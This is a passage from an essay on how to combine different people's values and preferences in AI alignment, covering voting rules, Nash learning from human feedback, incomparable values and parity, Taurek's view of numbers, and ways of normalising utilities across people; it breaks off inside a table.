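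*Nash learning from human feedback*, which Munos and colleagues proposed, applies the idea to a whole language model. Developers train a network to predict which of two answers people would prefer, without giving either a score of its own. They then look for the model π that does best against its toughest opponent:

π* = the π that maximises the minimum, over all rivals π′, of P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that people prefer an answer from π to an answer from π′. In practice the model plays against versions of itself, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. For one prompt, a finite list of answers and no penalty, the solution is exactly the maximal lottery. (This Nash is the equilibrium of a contest and has nothing to do with the Nash product.)

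The lottery can give strange results when the margins are unequal. Suppose that out of ten annotators, four rank the answers A-B-C, two rank them B-C-A, and four rank them C-A-B. A then leads B by 0.6, while B's lead over C and C's lead over A are only 0.2. The maximal lottery gives A and B a 20 per cent chance each and C 60 per cent. C's probability grows with A's lead over B, so annotators who switch to preferring A over B can make A less likely to be chosen. The Borda count puts A first here, and under that method ranking an answer higher never hurts its chances.

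Allowing a rule to randomise also doesn't guarantee minorities any influence. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, consider the case where a bare majority prefers one of two answers. Standard reward learning and Nash learning both give that answer every time, if nothing holds the model close to its starting point. If the split moves from 51–49 to 49–51, the model switches entirely to the other answer. Giving each answer as often as it is somebody's favourite would avoid this, but pairwise shares don't contain enough information to do so. If half of the annotators rank the answers A-B-C and half C-B-A, every pair splits evenly. The data are the same if half rank them B-A-C and half C-A-B, but B is nobody's favourite in the first case and the favourite of half the annotators in the second. Kim and colleagues instead work out which shares of favourites are compatible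 with the data, and choose answers roughly in proportion to those.

### How much people care

The main objection to the ordinalist view is that it treats a whim and a desperate need alike. If two people slightly prefer one plan and a third person would lose her home under it, a majority vote picks that plan. A different way of counting rankings wouldn't help, because with only two options there are no cycles and Arrow's theorem doesn't apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a result by Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey that total utility is highest when each person's vote counts in proportion to her stake, which is the difference in utility between the two options for her. Equal votes are therefore best only when everyone has the same stake.

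Rankings also leave out who is badly off. Suppose Peter is rich, Paul is poor, and a proposal would give some of Peter's money to Paul. Paul is in favour and Peter is against. Neither would change his mind if Paul were rich and Peter poor. A rule that uses only rankings, and treats every pair of options in the same way, therefore has to approve both transfers or neither. Arrow's conditions allow a rule to use facts about the options, such as who is poor in each. But then the result depends partly on something other than people's rankings, and somebody has to decide how much it should count.

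Training data for language models have the same gap. When people split evenly between two answers, they may hardly care which one the model gives, or the two halves may be bitterly opposed. Ideally, a system would behave differently in these two cases, but the split is the same in both.

Ordinalists can answer that people have a strong reason to exaggerate their stakes if declared stakes count. That is true, but the Borda count can also be manipulated by lying, so it is not much of a reason to prefer rankings in general. Their better answer is that voting and evaluation are different tasks. A vote has to give people an equal say and produce a result they can check, and equal ballots do both without anyone having to judge whose needs are greater. Someone working out which outcome would be best for everyone has no such reason to ignore the size of the stakes. A reward model is used for both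 tasks at once, since its training counts annotators' choices like ballots and developers then use the totals to measure how good an answer is.

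## The view that values share no single scale

Sums, Nash products and voting rules all assume that people can rank their options. Many philosophers doubt that people always can. A person may know a great deal about two careers and still not judge either one better or the two equally good. If so, no single set of weights correctly describes even her own values, and a sum over several such people adds up numbers that misdescribe each of them.

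### No unit, or no ranking

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values have no common measure. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies this argument to AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act on human values. The paper claims that for such values "there is no right weighting to know".

*Hard Choices* (Chang 2017) distinguishes incommensurability from incomparability. Two things are incommensurable if no common unit measures their value, and incomparable if they can't be ranked at all. Incommensurability is easy to believe in, because if one unit measured what children and beach holidays contribute to a good life, losing a child would be as bad as missing some number of holidays. But things without a common unit can still be ranked. A lifetime's achievement clearly adds more to a life than a slice of apple pie, even though nobody can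 measure both in the same unit.

So the lack of a common unit is a problem for adding values but not for ranking them. An ordinalist could accept everything Berlin said about common measures and still use voting. An objection that also applies to voting has to show that people's rankings are incomplete.

### The small-improvement argument

Suppose Maya is choosing between law, which offers more financial security, and philosophy, which offers more intellectual excitement. After long thought she judges that neither career would be better for her. If the two were equally good, anything better than law would also be better than philosophy, including law with a slightly higher salary. But Maya doesn't think the raise makes law better than philosophy. So the two careers were not equally good, although neither was better.

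All the comparisons must be about the same thing, in this case how good a career is for Maya. Otherwise the raise might make law better in one sense while law and philosophy were compared in another. Chang cites experimental evidence that people do make judgements that fit this pattern, though that doesn't establish that the judgements are correct.

If values share no single scale, no utility function can represent them. A utility function gives each option a number, and of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. It would therefore have to rank a career in law above or below one in philosophy, or rank them so exactly equal that any raise in either career would make it the better one.

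Ranges of numbers look more promising. We could say that one option is better than another only if its whole range lies above the other's. Law could run from 1 to 2, law with the raise from 3 to 4, and philosophy from 1.5 to 3.5, which fits all of Maya's judgements so far. But suppose philosophy can improve slightly too, with a lighter teaching load that makes it better than before but not better than law. Then:

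- The bottom of "law with the raise" is above the top of "law".
- The top of "law" is at or above the bottom of "philosophy with less teaching".
- The bottom of "philosophy with less teaching" is above the top of "philosophy".
- The top of "philosophy" is at or above the bottom of "law with the raise".

Together, these place the bottom of the range for "law with the raise" above itself, which is impossible. *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value* (Muñoz 2022) draws on the general result that ranges can never represent a case of this form, which requires only two careers and a small improvement to each.

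### Parity

Chang uses the term "parity" for the relation between Maya's careers. Two options are on a par if they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang starts from the difference in value between two options, which can have a size and can favour one side. Parity sounds contradictory to anyone who instead pictures values as weights on a balance.

| Relation | Does the difference favour one option? | Is the difference zero? |
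| --- | --- | --- |
| One is better | Yes | No |
| Equally good | No | Yes |
| On a par | No | No |

Her everyday example is lemon sorbet and apple pie. The sorbet is tart and refreshing and the pie is sweet and comforting, so they taste good in different ways, but that difference may not make either one better. Parity typically arises between options that offer very different kinds of value and are "in the same neighbourhood" overall. A thimbleful of sorbet is not on a par with a generous slice of pie.

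Chang resists calling such options incomparable. People choose careers and cities for reasons, and sometimes conclude that they have most reason to choose one of them. She thinks they could not rationally do this if the options were incomparable. The philosopher Joseph Raz answered that simply wanting one of two incomparable desserts can make it rational to choose it. Chang replies that if wanting that dessert matters, it should have counted in the comparison from the start, and if it doesn't, bringing it in changes the question. This dispute matters less for combining values than the difference between parity and equality does, because a single number for each of Maya's careers misrepresents her whether the careers are on a par or incomparable.

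Treating a gap as indifference can also distort a group's ranking. Ana and Ben are planning a holiday. Ana finds Lisbon and Barcelona on a par. A boat trip would make Lisbon better for her, but still not better than Barcelona. Ben gets seasick, so he ranks Lisbon first, Barcelona second and Lisbon with the boat trip last. Under the stronger form of unanimity used with Harsanyi's theorem, the group prefers an option if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative. Ana has no preference between Lisbon and Barcelona, so the group follows Ben and ranks Lisbon higher. For the same reason, it ranks Barcelona above Lisbon with the boat trip. By transitivity, it must then rank Lisbon without the boat trip above Lisbon with it, even though Ana prefers Lisbon with the trip.

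But Ana and Ben disagree about the boat trip, and Ben gets his way without anyone weighing his seasickness against her enjoyment. Such a rule favours whoever has the fewest gaps in their ranking. The strong form of unanimity seemed harmless when everyone could rank every option, but it needs a new defence when some people can't.

### Ignorance and vagueness

Maya's judgements have other explanations, which lead to different conclusions about averaging. Suppose law scores 8 for security and 4 for interest, and philosophy scores 4 and 8. The raise increases law's security score to 8.5. If security has weight w and interest has weight 1 − w, the totals are as follows.

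| Weight on security | Law | Law with the raise | Philosophy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.25 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 5.6 |

Say that every weight between 0.4 and 0.6 is reasonable. On the ignorance reading, one of these weights is correct and Maya doesn't know which. Averaging is then the right response, as it was for the friends guessing how much Ana would enjoy Norway. If the weights are equally likely, she should use 0.5 and take the law job with the raise.

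The philosopher John Broome has defended the vagueness reading, on which "a better career for Maya" has no exact meaning and each weight is one way of making it precise. The average weight is then permissible, but no better justified than 0.43 or 0.58. If the careers are on a par, law with the raise is not better than philosophy, but the average weight of 0.5 ranks it higher, so averaging gives a false answer.

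The ignorance reading is stronger than defenders of parity tend to allow. Maya can be sure that law with the raise beats law without it, because it is the same job plus money, and still have only a hazy idea of how law compares with philosophy. She would then hesitate before and after the raise, even if an exact scale existed.

Chang answers with cases where the chooser is the authority. If you taste the sorbet and the pie, you know whether either tastes better to you. Adding whipped cream to the pie may improve it without making it tastier than the sorbet. The same could be true of a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headache. She adds that we don't need complete certainty. You can be sure enough that you turned off the kitchen lights to skip going back to check, and you can be sure enough in the same way that neither of two options is better.

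This makes parity plausible for desserts. But authority over one's own tastes may not extend to fine comparisons between very different tastes, and the argument relies on those comparisons. Ignorance must account for at least some of the difficulty of choosing between careers, because so much about how they would turn out is unknown. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Even if he could predict exactly what each option would achieve, it seems the choice would still be hard. Wang reports that most philosophers working on the question agree, though some still attribute the difficulty to ignorance.

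Chang objects that vagueness makes hard choices too easy. If it is indeterminate which career is better, Maya may choose however she likes, even by tossing a coin, and that seems wrong for a career. But Wang observes that an arbitrary pick between Lisbon and Barcelona is appropriate, although the choice has the same structure. The reluctance to toss a coin may therefore come from the high stakes of a career and not from parity, so vagueness remains a serious rival to parity.

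### Machines that never find a choice hard

AI systems already decide some things outright, such as which news people see. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang expects such systems to spread and argues that they should recognise hard choices. In her view, a machine could always permissibly pick at random when faced with uncertainty, incomparability or vagueness, but not when two options are on a par.

This is because Chang thinks people can create new reasons by committing themselves when options are on a par. Maya can commit herself to intellectual excitement, which gives her a reason to choose philosophy that she didn't have before. She may then have most reason to become a philosopher, while someone just like her who commits to security may have most reason to become a lawyer. Maya can also drift into one of the careers, which Chang also considers rational. A career app that scored both options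 and recommended the higher would be making the commitment for her. Chang proposes that it instead recognise the choice as hard and leave it to her.

Settling a choice by commitment works best when one person is deciding about her own life. Chang also mentions taxes, healthcare budgets and war, where no one person's commitment could settle the matter. If Ana commits to one plan for the shared budget and Ben to another, each has a new reason to favor their own plan, but they still need a rule for combining those reasons.

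Wang asks whether current designs could detect such choices. (Wang calls two options "incommensurable" when neither is better and they are not equal.) AI agents with several objectives usually handle them in one of two ways, the first of which is a weighted sum. For example, the planning software in a self-driving car typically scores each possible path by adding weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, with weights that engineers tune in test scenarios. A weighted sum always scores one path higher than the other or both the same, so it can never show that a choice is hard.

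The other method, Pareto optimisation, discards an option only if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. In one study of liver transplants, researchers simulated hundreds of allocation policies, compared them on total deaths, regional inequality and transport distance, and left policymakers to choose among the remaining policies. This avoids fixing weights, but it leaves easy choices unresolved as well as hard ones. If eating a piece of cake is one objective and preventing the Holocaust is another, Pareto optimisation will not discard the option of eating the cake. The method also doesn't distinguish hard choices from ties. A shopper may be indifferent between 3 apples with 4 oranges and 1 apple with 7 oranges, or she may be unable to rank them, and both baskets remain either way.

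Data about people's choices have the same limitation. If someone picks Lisbon over Barcelona, she may have preferred it all along, picked it arbitrarily, or found the choice hard and formed a preference by thinking it over. A reward model trained on her choice treats all three cases as a preference for Lisbon. Asking people to mark hard choices would help only if they could tell finding a choice hard from being unsure or indifferent, and Wang doubts that most people can do this reliably.

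Wang's proposed remedy is to run several reward models with slightly different weights and to count one option as better only if all of them agree. With the weights 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the models agree that the raise improves law but disagree about law and philosophy, with or without the raise. A bigger raise, one that took law's security score above 10, would bring them all round to law. This is the pattern that the small-improvement argument describes. (A set of utility functions is also a standard formal model of incomplete rankings.)

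Wang's claim about optimisers needs a qualification, since each model in the remedy's set is an ordinary optimiser. A single weighted sum cannot identify a hard choice, but several together can. Somebody still has to decide which weights belong in the set. If the weights ran from 0.3 to 0.7, many more choices would count as hard, and a system that handed them all to people would be of little use and, as Wang accepts, dangerous in a moving car. The alternative is to let a system resolve hard choices itself by revising its own objectives, but Wang is wary of that because the system may change them for the worse.

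### Norms for a role

Suppose two patients prefer the same doctor, one because she is honest and the other because she is reassuring. If the doctor can reassure them only by being less than truthful, they will want different things from her. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences represent values poorly for this kind of reason. A preference shows which option someone favours but not why, so it is a weak guide to what that person would endorse in a new situation. People construct preferences from richer concepts such as honesty, health or beauty, which both describe and evaluate things.

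Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each value separately, then trades the values off against each other as far as she is willing, and finally decides. When buying groceries, most people readily trade quality against cost, so a single reward function can work well for a shopping assistant. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and comfort without political freedom may be unwilling or unable to trade one for the other, and an assistant using a reward function would make the trade for her without giving reasons.

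They propose instead to align each AI system with norms for its role, negotiated by the people it affects. They think developers already do something like this without describing it that way. Annotators who compare a language model's answers usually judge whether each answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, so they are judging what a good assistant would say rather than what they personally want. On this account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows the user's values. When the user faces a hard choice, it provides information but stays neutral about which option is best. It also refuses to harm others on the user's behalf.

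Norms can also protect people whom a count of preferences would override. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a model that generates copyrighted stories, but a norm could give the copyright holders a veto, however many users want the stories.

The proposal's main advantage is that people can agree on a norm without agreeing on how to rank outcomes. Drivers with different destinations, for example, can all accept the same rules of the road. When people disagree about the norms, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms that people would hypothetically agree to. Identifying these requires a theory of what each side would accept, which raises the familiar problem of choosing a disagreement point. They also note that people who disagree can run separate systems where a system has little effect on others. This option suits writing assistants better than weapons, because weapons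 affect others more.

Wang objects that the norms for a role can also produce hard choices. An assistant that should be both truthful and kind will face cases where it can't fully be both. Role-based norms reduce the number of trade-offs a system has to make, but may leave the remaining ones just as hard.

### A graph instead of a sum

Values that are more specific than "truthful" and "kind" might conflict less often. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) define a value by what a person pays attention to when choosing, if she sees doing so as part of living well and not just as a means to something else. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend will check that it is open and look for a place that allows an intimate conversation, but only the second reflects a value. Under this definition, "honesty" splits into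 several values. One person attends to how strong her evidence is, another to how a listener might misunderstand her, and a third to whether she is being true to herself.

Klingefjord and colleagues object to averaging values for two reasons. Different values suit different circumstances, and an average does not record which value suits which circumstance. People also learn, so an average gives weight to outlooks that many have outgrown. The researchers propose collecting values in a "moral graph" instead. Its points are values, and an arrow from one value to another means that, in a given context, a majority thought a person would become wiser by moving from the first to the second. "Wiser" means that the second value clarifies what really mattered about the first, or balances it with something else that matters.

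They tried this with 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant considered how a chatbot should respond to one of three messages: one from a Christian girl asking whether to have an abortion, one from a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do homework, or one asking the chatbot to describe the weapons used by the January 6 rioters. GPT-4 interviewed the participants to draw out their values. It then wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether the people in the stories had become wiser.

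The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought the graph fair even if their own value wasn't ranked the wisest. One value, "Informed Autonomy", came from a woman who had considered an abortion herself. It rose to the top of the ranking as more people took part, although nobody had named her an expert.

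The agreement is striking on such divisive topics, but the method made it more likely. The researchers had GPT-4 write the stories so that each change would look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that the model's biases could influence the results. A fairer test would also show participants equally persuasive stories in which people change in the opposite direction.

The graph doesn't avoid aggregation either. Each arrow depends on a majority vote. Klingefjord and colleagues find the winning values in a context with PageRank, the algorithm Google developed for ranking web pages, which scores each value by adding up contributions from the values that point to it. The result is still a sum, but of judgements about which values improve on others, made separately for each context. This preserves much more of people's reasons than a sum of preferences does. It works better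 for advice, where a thoughtful reply may satisfy both sides, than for a conflict in which one side must lose. Klingefjord and colleagues concede this, and Ana and Ben's budget is such a conflict.

Several researchers behind the moral graph have since joined Zhi-Xuan to develop "thick models of value" (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, *Full-Stack Alignment*, 2025).

### Losses to different people

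Maya's difficulty arises within one life, but the philosopher John Taurek denied that values add up across lives, even when everyone stands to lose the same thing. He points out in *Should the numbers count?* (Taurek, 1977) that many people's minor headaches do not "add up to anyone's experiencing a migraine". He thought the same of deaths. If we can save either five people or a sixth, each of the six stands to lose one life, and nobody would lose five. Taurek would toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance of being saved.

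Muñoz explains the structure of this view with an example. Aaron and Alex each need half of a scarce drug to survive, and Betty needs all of it. On Taurek's view, an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. But if two outcomes save different people from the same harm, neither is better, however many people each one saves. So saving Aaron and Alex is better than saving Aaron alone, while saving Betty is neither better nor worse than either. This ranking has the same pattern as Maya's careers, with Betty in the place of philosophy, so giving each outcome a single fixed number can't represent it either.

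Muñoz represents each outcome with a list that has one entry for each person. With entries in the order Aaron, Alex, Betty, saving Aaron and Alex is (1, 1, 0), saving Aaron alone is (1, 0, 0), and saving Betty is (0, 0, 1). One list ranks above another only if it is higher in some entry and lower in none. Each person can therefore prevent the group from ranking one outcome above another, which is an extreme case of the shared vetoes that Gibbard derived from Arrow's conditions.

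The view is far more radical than parity. A large enough raise for Maya would make law better than philosophy, but on this view no number of additional survivors makes saving Aaron's side better than saving Betty. Muñoz describes a moderate version, in which we should save the larger group if it is larger by some margin. With a margin of ten, we should save a hundred people rather than one, but we needn't save five rather than one. This version is easier to accept, but it adds up lives and then ignores small differences between the totals, so it gives up Taurek's claim that lives don't add.

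Even someone who accepts that claim can reject his conclusion. In *Why the numbers should sometimes count*, Sanders (1988) grants that losses to different people do not sum, even when ten billion people would die on one side and one on the other. Sanders still holds that the numbers are always ethically relevant, because the loss of persons matters as well as the loss to each of them.

Another argument for saving the greater number doesn't add up anyone's losses. Suppose Aaron, Alex and Betty have to choose a policy before they know which of them will need the full dose, and each is equally likely to. A policy of saving the two gives each person a two-thirds chance of survival, while a coin toss gives each a half, so all three prefer the first policy. Once Betty knows that she needs the full dose, she can fairly say that she no longer has that chance, as the patient could in reply to Harsanyi's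 "great lottery of life". The argument is therefore less persuasive as an answer to Betty than as advice to a hospital, or to the designers of an AI system, who have to choose a rule before they know whom it will affect.

### Whether acting already implies weights

A common reply to this view is that everyone who acts makes trade-offs. A self-driving car has to take some path, and that choice gives some weight to safety and some to speed, even if nobody states the weights.

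The reply is right about systems that follow a fixed weighted sum, and about designers who believe they have avoided a trade-off by leaving a default in place, but it is wrong about behaviour in general. Suppose Maya chooses law over philosophy. In the table above, that fits any weight on security of 0.5 or more. The following year she turns down law with the raise and takes up philosophy, which fits only a weight of about 0.47 or less. No fixed weight fits both choices, and if the careers are on a par, neither choice was a mistake. Even a weight that fits all of a person's choices doesn't show that she was right to trade the values off at that rate.

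Inconsistent trade-offs can lead public bodies to achieve less with the same money. Suppose a transport ministry spends $1 million for each life it saves on the roads and $10 million for each life it saves on the railways. If it moved $10 million from rail to road, it would save ten more lives on the roads and one fewer on the railways. Most people would regard the present spending as wasteful, and consistent weights would prevent that waste. This is a strong reason to use a single rate when the same good is at stake in each case. It gives much less support to a single rate between different goods, such as lives and political freedom, and Taurek would reject the argument even for lives.

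### Trading down

A more technical reply is that people with gaps in their rankings can make themselves worse off through a series of reasonable-looking choices. Suppose Maya has an offer in law with the raise. She exchanges it for a place in philosophy, which is on a par with it. She then exchanges philosophy for law without the raise, which is on a par with philosophy. She now has a worse version of what she started with, although she never accepted anything worse than what she gave up. If she would also pay a small fee to get the raise back, someone could take her money again and again, which economists call a money pump.

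Zhi-Xuan and colleagues review the debate over whether such cases show that a rational agent must be able to rank everything. Johan Gustafsson argued in 2022 that they do, and used the result to defend the other von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Elliott Thornley replied that an agent with gaps in its ranking is safe if it never accepts an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule Maya may still leave law for philosophy, but once she has turned down law with the raise, she may not go back to law without it. Sami Petersen formalized the idea and proposed a rule that protects such agents from money pumps in general.

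So gaps don't inevitably lead to losses, but the money pump still shows that someone with gaps can't treat each choice in isolation. Under Thornley's rule, two people with the same values and the same options may have to choose differently because of what each turned down earlier. Maya can follow this rule without much trouble, since she will remember leaving a better-paid job. An AI system that makes thousands of choices for many people would need a record of the options it had rejected for them, and its designers would have to decide how far back in that record the system should look.

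## Whether different people's values have a common unit

Suppose Ana and Ben can rank everything, and their choices among gambles determine a utility function for each. Adding their utilities still requires a common unit, though not a common zero. The dispute is therefore about the number k by which we multiply Ben's utilities. Any of the three plans can win depending on the size of k, so anyone who wants to add their values has to explain how to choose k.

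### What each kind of comparison makes possible

In 1970, Sen extended Arrow's framework so that a rule could use people's utilities and not just their rankings. He found that even with interval-scale utilities, every rule that meets Arrow's other conditions is still a dictatorship if nothing links one person's scale to another's.

*Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) gives a short proof of the key step. Arrow's independence condition requires a rule to rank two options using only people's utilities for those two. Plans Y and Z are worth 5 and 0 to Ana. If we knew only her ranking, we could replace these numbers with any others in the same order, such as 100 and 3. An interval scale allows the same replacement, because we can multiply all of Ana's utilities by 19.4 and add 3. We can find a multiplier and a constant like these for any two numbers in the same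 order, so for two options at a time an interval scale conveys no more than a ranking does. Ana's gambles also show where Y lies between X and Z, but a rule that satisfies independence can't use that information.

*Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006) surveys what changes when people's utilities can be compared. D'Aspremont and Gevers proved the result for comparable gains in 1977, and Roberts proved the one for comparable levels in 1980. The table lists the main cases under Arrow's other conditions, leaving aside ties and some technical requirements. The cases with ratios also assume that all utilities are positive.

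| What we can compare | Changes that must not affect the ranking | Rules that remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing between people | each person's u becomes au + b, with their own a and b | dictatorship |
| Gains and losses | u becomes au + b, with the same a for everyone | weighted sums, or the plain sum if everyone counts alike |
| Levels | the same order-preserving change for everyone | following one person or one position, such as the worst-off |
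| Gains and levels | u becomes au + b, with the same a and b for everyone | the sum, maximin and some mixtures |
| Ratios within each person's scale | u becomes au, with their own a | products, with each utility raised to a fixed power |
| Ratios between people too | u becomes au, with the same a for everyone | all of these, and sums of square roots or other powers |

Adding values therefore requires knowing whether Ana gains more from X than Ben loses, while maximin requires knowing whether Ana under Z is worse off than Ben under X, but not by how much. Multiplying values requires neither comparison, but d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) point out in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* that a fixed zero on everyone's scale is already information shared between people.

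Even if we can compare both gains and levels between people, our choice of rule is still restricted. Suppose a rule for two people ranks levels of 10 and 10 as exactly as good as 8 and 14. This ranking must stay the same under any change of scale that applies to both people. If we stretch or shrink the scale around 10, then 8 and 14 can become 6 and 18, or 9 and 12, so the rule must rank those pairs as exactly as good as 10 and 10 too. Roberts concludes that, without some independent standard of measurement, such a rule can't become more averse to inequality as inequality grows.

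To add gains, we also need to know more than which of two gains is larger. Suppose a plan would help Ana more than it would hurt Ben, and hurt Ben more than it would hurt Cara. If Ana gains 12 and the others lose 6 and 5, the total rises. If she gains 10, it falls, although the order of the three changes is the same. Roberts proves that a rule that uses only this order, for the two options being compared, must give equal weight to two people and none to anybody else. To do better, we have to consider other options. Suppose a third option would leave Ben worse off than the plan does, by an amount equal to Cara's loss. Ben's total loss under that option would equal his and Cara's losses under the plan combined, so we can compare it with Ana's gain.

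### Where a common unit might come from

In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins declared comparisons between people's utilities meaningless, and many economists still avoid them. Roberts distinguishes comparisons that make no sense from comparisons we lack the information to make. It is hard to know what "Ana is three times as well off as Ben" would mean, but "Ana gains more from this than Ben loses" is much easier to understand, even when we can't tell whether it is true. If we lack only information, we can estimate. For example, a utilitarian who knows only people's rankings has no reason to expect one step in a ranking to be larger than another, and counting every step as equal gives the Borda count.

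Harsanyi looked for the unit in shared psychology. He thought general laws determine people's preferences, so everyone would have the same basic preferences if we set aside their personal characteristics. We could then use those preferences to compare being Ana under plan X with being Ben under plan Z. D'Aspremont and Gevers call this common preference a "Holy Grail" and leave open whether people who looked for it would agree on what they found.

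Harsanyi's argument has a gap even if he was right about the laws. With Ben's upbringing and temperament, Ana might rank the plans as he does. We would then know what she would choose if she were like Ben, but not how good it is to be like Ben under plan Z compared with being like Ana under plan X. Arrow discussed such comparisons, in which someone decides that she would rather be herself in one situation than another person in a different one. People do make these judgements, but they compare levels, which is enough for maximin but not for a sum.

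Sen made the more modest proposal that we can sometimes compare people's gains and losses without an exact exchange rate between them. He observed that we readily accept that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost. If a million Romans had each lost as much as Nero gained on some provisional scale, the verdict would change only if his unit counted for more than a million of theirs.

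Under what Sen called partial comparability, we allow a range of exchange rates and rank one option above another only if it has the higher sum at every rate in the range. Suppose we are confident only that k, the multiplier for Ben's utilities, is between 1 and 1.4. Then Z comes last, because X and Y both beat it throughout that range, but X and Y stay unranked, because X wins below 1.25 and Y wins above it. If we could narrow the range to between 1.3 and 1.4, Y would rank first. Partial comparability is probably the most believable account of what people know about each other. It lets us rank many options when the case is lopsided but few when it is close, so the group's ranking has gaps, as Maya's did.

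A third view is that the exchange rate is a moral choice, not a measurement. In d'Aspremont and Gevers's account, someone has to choose comparable utility functions before any rule can combine them, and "thoroughly rational observers" can disagree about the choice. The economist Peter Hammond described the numbers as the worth of different people's utilities to whoever is choosing, rather than facts about those people. This view avoids the measurement problem but loses much of the appeal of adding utilities. If k expresses how much the chooser thinks Ben should count, the sum reflects that judgement, and people who reject the judgement have no reason to accept the sum.

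### Normalisation

Normalisation tries to get a unit from the utility functions themselves. Two methods have attracted most attention. Range normalisation gives everyone's best option a 1 and everyone's worst a 0:

(u(x) − lowest u) / (highest u − lowest u).

Variance normalisation equalises the spread of everyone's utilities by dividing them by their standard deviation:

u(x) / s, where s = √(the average of (u − mean u)²).

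Subtracting the mean as well would make no difference to the ranking.

For Ana and Ben, the range method amounts to setting k at 1.43 and the variance method to setting it at 1.42, so both pick Y. We can add a fourth plan, W, that nobody would choose. It would be a disaster for Ana, at −40, and no better for Ben than X, at 0.

| | X | Y | Z | W | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Range sum | 1 | 1.07 | 1 | | Y |
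| Variance sum | 2.45 | 2.62 | 2.44 | | Y |
| Range sum with W | 1 | 1.47 | 1.80 | 0 | Z |
| Variance sum with W | 0.50 | 1.61 | 2.37 | −2.02 | Z |

Both methods now pick Z, Ana's least favourite of the original three plans. Adding a plan that would hurt her widened her range, so the distance between X and Z, which used to be the whole range, is now a fifth of it. She has therefore lost most of her influence over the choice among the original plans, and the implied k has risen to about 7.

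D'Aspremont and Gevers report that Arrow criticised range normalisation on these grounds. They reply that the problem seems to disappear if the list already includes the worst outcome each person can imagine. But this is hardly better, because the choice between three budget plans then depends on how much Ana dreads torture compared with how much Ben does.

Sen's result helps explain this dependence on other options. A rule that starts from separate interval scales has to break independence, or another of Arrow's conditions, to avoid dictatorship. Many social choice theorists therefore say that we can either compare people's welfare or drop independence. Baccelli (2022) argues in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* that using the other options is itself a way of making comparisons between people, so these are not really alternatives. Range normalisation, for example, doesn't assume that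 Ana's and Ben's scales share a unit, but it treats her move from worst to best as equal to his.

### The case for variance

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) defend the variance method, mainly as a way to choose between rival moral theories. Such theories often lack an obvious exchange rate. For example, average utilitarianism ranks populations by average well-being and total utilitarianism by the sum. If we assume that the two agree about how much is at stake in a world with one inhabitant, then in our world of billions the stakes are enormous for the total view and tiny for the average view. The total view would then settle almost every decision about population, even for someone who thought it unlikely to be true. If we assume instead that they agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average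 view would settle almost every decision.

Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors propose that theories with equal credence should have equal influence, and they use the example of Sophie to show how range normalisation fails to achieve this. Sophie has 99 per cent credence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1 per cent in an absolutist theory that sorts acts into permissible and forbidden. A murderer is at the door, and she can save her family by lying. Range normalisation makes the lie as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so she must tell the truth. A theory that puts everything at one end of its scale or the other gets far more influence than one that puts most things near the middle. Variance normalisation reduces this advantage, because a theory that uses only the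 two ends has a high variance for its range.

They also offer two formal arguments. In the first, each person's utilities are the coordinates of a point in space. Ana's point is (10, 5, 0), which is about 7.1 from the nearest point of complete indifference, (5, 5, 5). Ben's is (0, 4, 7), which is about 5.0 from the nearest such point. Someone who is indifferent between all the options has no influence on which option has the highest sum, so we can measure a person's say by this distance, which is proportional to the standard deviation. Equal say then means equal variance. But the argument depends on measuring distance in a straight line. If we count only the largest difference in any one coordinate, the same reasoning leads to range normalisation. The three philosophers accept that the straight-line measure isn't obviously correct.

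The second argument is better. If we don't yet know what anyone else wants and we give a theory a tiny amount of extra weight, the chance that this tips a decision from B to A is proportional to how much better A is according to the theory. The gain from tipping it, according to the theory, is that same difference. The expected benefit is therefore proportional to the difference squared, and averaging squared differences over all pairs of options gives twice the variance. So equalising variance gives every theory the same expected benefit from a little more weight. If we ignore the size of the gain and equalise only the chance of tipping a decision, we should equalise the average size of the difference between two options.

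Variance normalisation also discourages some exaggeration. If Ana pretends that Y is as bad for her as Z, the range sums become 1, 0.57 and 1, which brings X level with Z. The variance sums become 2.12, 1.40 and 2.44, so her lie gives Z the budget. Claiming extreme preferences increases the spread of her values, so the method scales them down more. No method of this kind is immune to lying, though. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Stuart Armstrong, who worked on these methods with the same three philosophers, notes that variance normalisation resists it only under certain conditions, for example when people don't know what the others want.

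### Which options to count

We can normalise values afresh for each decision or once for all decisions. The first is easier to use, but it can lead us to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors give an example with three theories.

| | Credence | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theory R | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
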